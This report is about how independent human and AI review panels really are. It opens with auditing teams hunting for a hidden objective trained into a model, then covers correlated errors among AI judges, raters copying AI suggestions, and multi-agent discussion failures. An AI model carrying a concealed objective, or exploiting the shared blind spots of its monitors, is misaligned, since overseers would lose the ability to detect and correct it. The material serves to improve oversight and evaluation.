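The three successes are also weaker evidence for such audits than three independent successes would be, because all of the teams studied the same model. The researchers had trained the objective into that model using documents that the successful teams could search. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents, and then all three teams could fail together. The teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than staff who have checked 50 models and found nothing.

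Every team received a model with a hidden objective, so the experiment can't show how often auditors would report one that wasn't there. A company could measure this by giving several teams at each level of access a mix of altered and ordinary models, without saying which were which.

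## AI assistants and AI judges on the panel

AI systems can join a human panel in two roles. An AI assistant gives members information before they decide, such as a suggested label or a summary of an agent's logs. An AI judge gives its own verdict, which the panel counts along with the members' verdicts.

AI assistants and AI judges can both make a panel less independent than it looks. If five raters accept the same wrong suggestion from an AI assistant, they all miss the same problem, even if they never talk to each other. An AI judge doesn't influence the other members if its verdict is hidden from them, but several AI judges may make the same mistakes. If a labelling group of five people adds nine AI judges and takes the majority of all 14 votes, the AI judges can decide any case by themselves, even if they provide only as much information as two independent judges.

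### Do different models make different mistakes?

The figure of two comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 cases from each of four datasets. Three datasets tested reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence followed from another, and the study counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. The study calculated the effective number of judges from the average correlation between the models' errors.

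| Dataset | Effective judges, out of nine | Majority correct | Best single model correct | Majority correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

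Using models from different developers hardly helped. On MNLI, the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number to 1.93, and asking all nine to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

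Weighting votes by accuracy or with the Dawid-Skene method didn't help much either, closing at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority and a majority of judges with independent errors. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene did worse than a simple majority, which is unsurprising because the method assumes independent errors.

Ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three text datasets, about twice the models' number. This comparison favours people because the study defined the right answer as whatever most people said.

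*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) included newer models. Its main panel had ten judges, made by prompting five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, in two ways each. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and the effective number of independent judges was 3.5. On two other datasets, the effective numbers were 3.4 and 2.9.

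More accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on about 92% of the RewardBench pairs that all three judged, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If one of them is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose three judges independently err on 3% of pairs, but the key is wrong on 5%. When the key is wrong, nearly every correct verdict looks like an error. Each judge would then seem 92% accurate, and their errors would seem to have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key made little difference to their ten weaker judges, but such errors matter much more when the judges are accurate. Before concluding that the models share a blind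 spot, a company should therefore have experts recheck the pairs on which all the best models disagree with the key.

Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more than mixing developers did. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a dataset of safety-related answers, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

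The effective number can also be falsely reassuring. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to simulate a group of judges with the same weakness failing together. The majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation between votes fell, which raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0. They also tested rules designed to discount shared errors, and none reliably beat a plain majority. A developer choosing AI judges therefore needs to use cases with known answers to check which problems the judges miss together.

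### When every rater sees the same suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect a group of labellers. The researchers recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of health and vaccines in New York. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others worked without help.

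| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting them, including one that told people the suggestions came from an AI. Full agreement was most common when the software had already highlighted GPT-4's labels on the screen.

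A manager who saw five people agree so often might conclude that the labels had become more reliable, even though much of the agreement came from a single source. The suggestions also affected the results. Unaided groups applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while groups who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19.

The problem gets worse if the developer then uses the labels to test the same model. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when compared with those of the unaided groups. The same labels scored 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

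The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident. The task was subjective and had no answer key, so Schroeder and colleagues couldn't tell whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. Experts, or people with clearer instructions, might have resisted the suggestions more.

An AI assistant can make every rater more accurate and still increase the number of bad answers that the whole group misses. Suppose five raters each catch 60% of bad answers independently. A company gives them an assistant that flags 80% of the bad answers. The raters now catch 90% of the bad answers it flags but only 20% of the ones it doesn't, perhaps because they read those less carefully. Each rater now catches 76% of bad answers overall, and a majority vote catches 80%, up from 68%. But the chance that at least one rater catches a bad answer falls from 99% to 93%, so more than six times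 as many bad answers get past everyone. An assistant is therefore riskier for a group that starts an inquiry when any one rater objects than for a group that decides by majority vote.

### Before or after one's own judgment

Raters can keep their first judgments independent by recording them before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, and others saw them only after recording their own provisional answers.

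Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers when the AI disagreed, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. Answering first didn't make the task take longer.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who gave their own answers first were ignoring some good advice. But those who saw the AI's answers from the start were only marginally more accurate, because they copied its mistakes too. When radiologists saw the AI's answers hardly mattered for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because they check those more carefully.

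The people choosing a professor also discounted new information after making a first choice. A panel can avoid this by keeping both answers and combining them itself, so that nobody has to decide how much to trust the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that having an AI judge each case independently alongside people gave more accurate results than showing people its advice. The comparison used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, in areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. The finding also held when the advice came with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

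Other experiments show how strongly advice can influence experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

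In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings changed the ratings of inexperienced readers but not those of very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on those scans. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

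Reviewers seem to defer to AI advice more when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw AI advice gave assessments that were, on average, about halfway between their own unaided assessment and the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. A review board that opens an AI summary an hour before a release meeting is probably in a similar position.

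What an AI assistant shows people also affects how much they rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which raters checked facts with different kinds of AI help. They relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence. Showing them only search results or a debate between AIs didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, possibly because raters ignored this information.

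Asking people why they changed their minds can reveal some of this reliance. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. But when only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. On a panel that collects probabilities, such a change in confidence would look like new evidence.

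AI assistance can still be worthwhile overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a type of court ruling and found that people with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. Reviewers without the assistant were less accurate than the AI on every requirement they checked. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which a model was unsure. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong, so the people who saw the answers were little use as a check on the model's errors.

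### Advice from several AIs

A company might try to prevent overreliance by showing reviewers several AI opinions. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this in experiments with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions about either whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for people's first answers.

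Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people's final answers were right 74% of the time with three advisers and 71% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the AI majority switched to its answer:

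| AI advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| All five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one AI out of five dissented, people switched their answers significantly less often when predicting reoffending and dating, but not income. When three AIs agreed on a wrong income prediction, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI dissented. Asch's subjects also found it easier to resist a majority when one person disagreed with it.

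A dissenting AI also weakens good advice. People who had been wrong about someone's income switched their answer 90% of the time when all three AIs were right, but only 46% of the time when one of the three dissented. An AI told to always disagree would therefore make reviewers ignore more warnings as well as more false reassurance.

The advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Agreement among leading language models may be even more persuasive. People seem to treat unanimous agreement among AIs as strong evidence, but it is much weaker evidence than it appears if the models share errors.

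### Language models with divided information

AI agents can also review a case together, for example by each reading different logs and then discussing what they found. Like human groups, they may miss a hidden profile. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks first posted in 2025. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One knows that a river is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The bridge looks safe unless the agents combine these two facts.

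Across 15 models, groups with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model with all the information. The best groups, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for individuals who had all the facts.

Li and colleagues traced most of the gap to facts that nobody mentioned. On 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right only 4% of the time after an ordinary discussion, but 93% of the time when each agent had to share all its information in its first message. So the agents could combine the information once it was all in the conversation.

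A simple procedure achieved nearly as much without full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and remaining doubts, and voted. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80% this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups rose from 17% to 73%.

Dissent was less reliable. Telling one of four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% on a smaller set of tasks, but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Groups of three agents were right 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%, but the larger groups had different tasks, which may have been harder to solve by discussion.

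In *Consilience*, published in August 2026, Babu, Kaur and colleagues developed a more active way of running the discussion. After each message, every agent reports the probability it assigns to each answer. A controller uses these reports to measure uncertainty and disagreement, and checks whether the last message added new evidence. It then decides whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for clarification, seek a new fact or call on an agent who has said little. Before acting, the system can simulate the alternatives and replace a poor choice.

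With 12 models on HiddenBench tasks, this method was correct about 83% of the time, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the controller matched or beat agents that had all the information but didn't discuss it. A controller that followed fixed rules did better on average than one run by a language model. Removing the option to call on quiet agents did the most harm, which suggests that a human chair should also call on quiet members.

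The gain was smaller on a second set of tasks, about group travel, where the best controller averaged 67% and turn-taking averaged 50%. All these tasks also have a known answer that can be worked out from the agents' facts, but a real review may lack a crucial fact. If the logs are short enough, a company can avoid much of the problem by giving each AI all of them.

### Using AI to direct human effort

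AI judges have some advantages over people. They are cheap, don't get tired, and can work without seeing anyone else's verdict. If each case goes to a fresh session, the model has no memory of earlier cases, so a run of 500 harmless answers can't affect its next verdict. A company can also measure a model's hit rate by running it on thousands of cases with known answers, which would take a human rater weeks.

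Disagreement among models can also show where people should look. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models from different providers labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, following an early version of the labelling instructions. Two experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their reasoning. A language model used their labels and explanations to rewrite the instructions.

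AI labels matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time with the new instructions, and 57.8% of the time with instructions the same experts had developed over six months. The new method took each expert about three hours, but they already knew the material well from the six-month project, so someone new to the task would probably need longer. These results also come from only one project with two experts.

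The experts' time was much less useful when they only edited changes that an AI had proposed. The resulting instructions were hardly better than ones the AI had revised by itself. Experts seem to contribute more when they judge difficult cases themselves than when they approve an AI's work.

Disagreement can't reveal mistakes that all the models make. On MNLI, the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* disagreed about 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority was wrong on about 251 of these. People reviewing the disputed pairs could therefore catch up to 90% of the majority's mistakes, but they would have to read about two-thirds of all the pairs. The models agreed on the other 319 pairs but were all wrong on 29 of them, whereas there would probably have been no such pairs if their errors had been independent.

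People can check a random sample of the agreed cases to estimate how many mistakes remain, as they can with answers that two human raters both pass. In this example, a sample of 50 would contain four or five mistakes on average.
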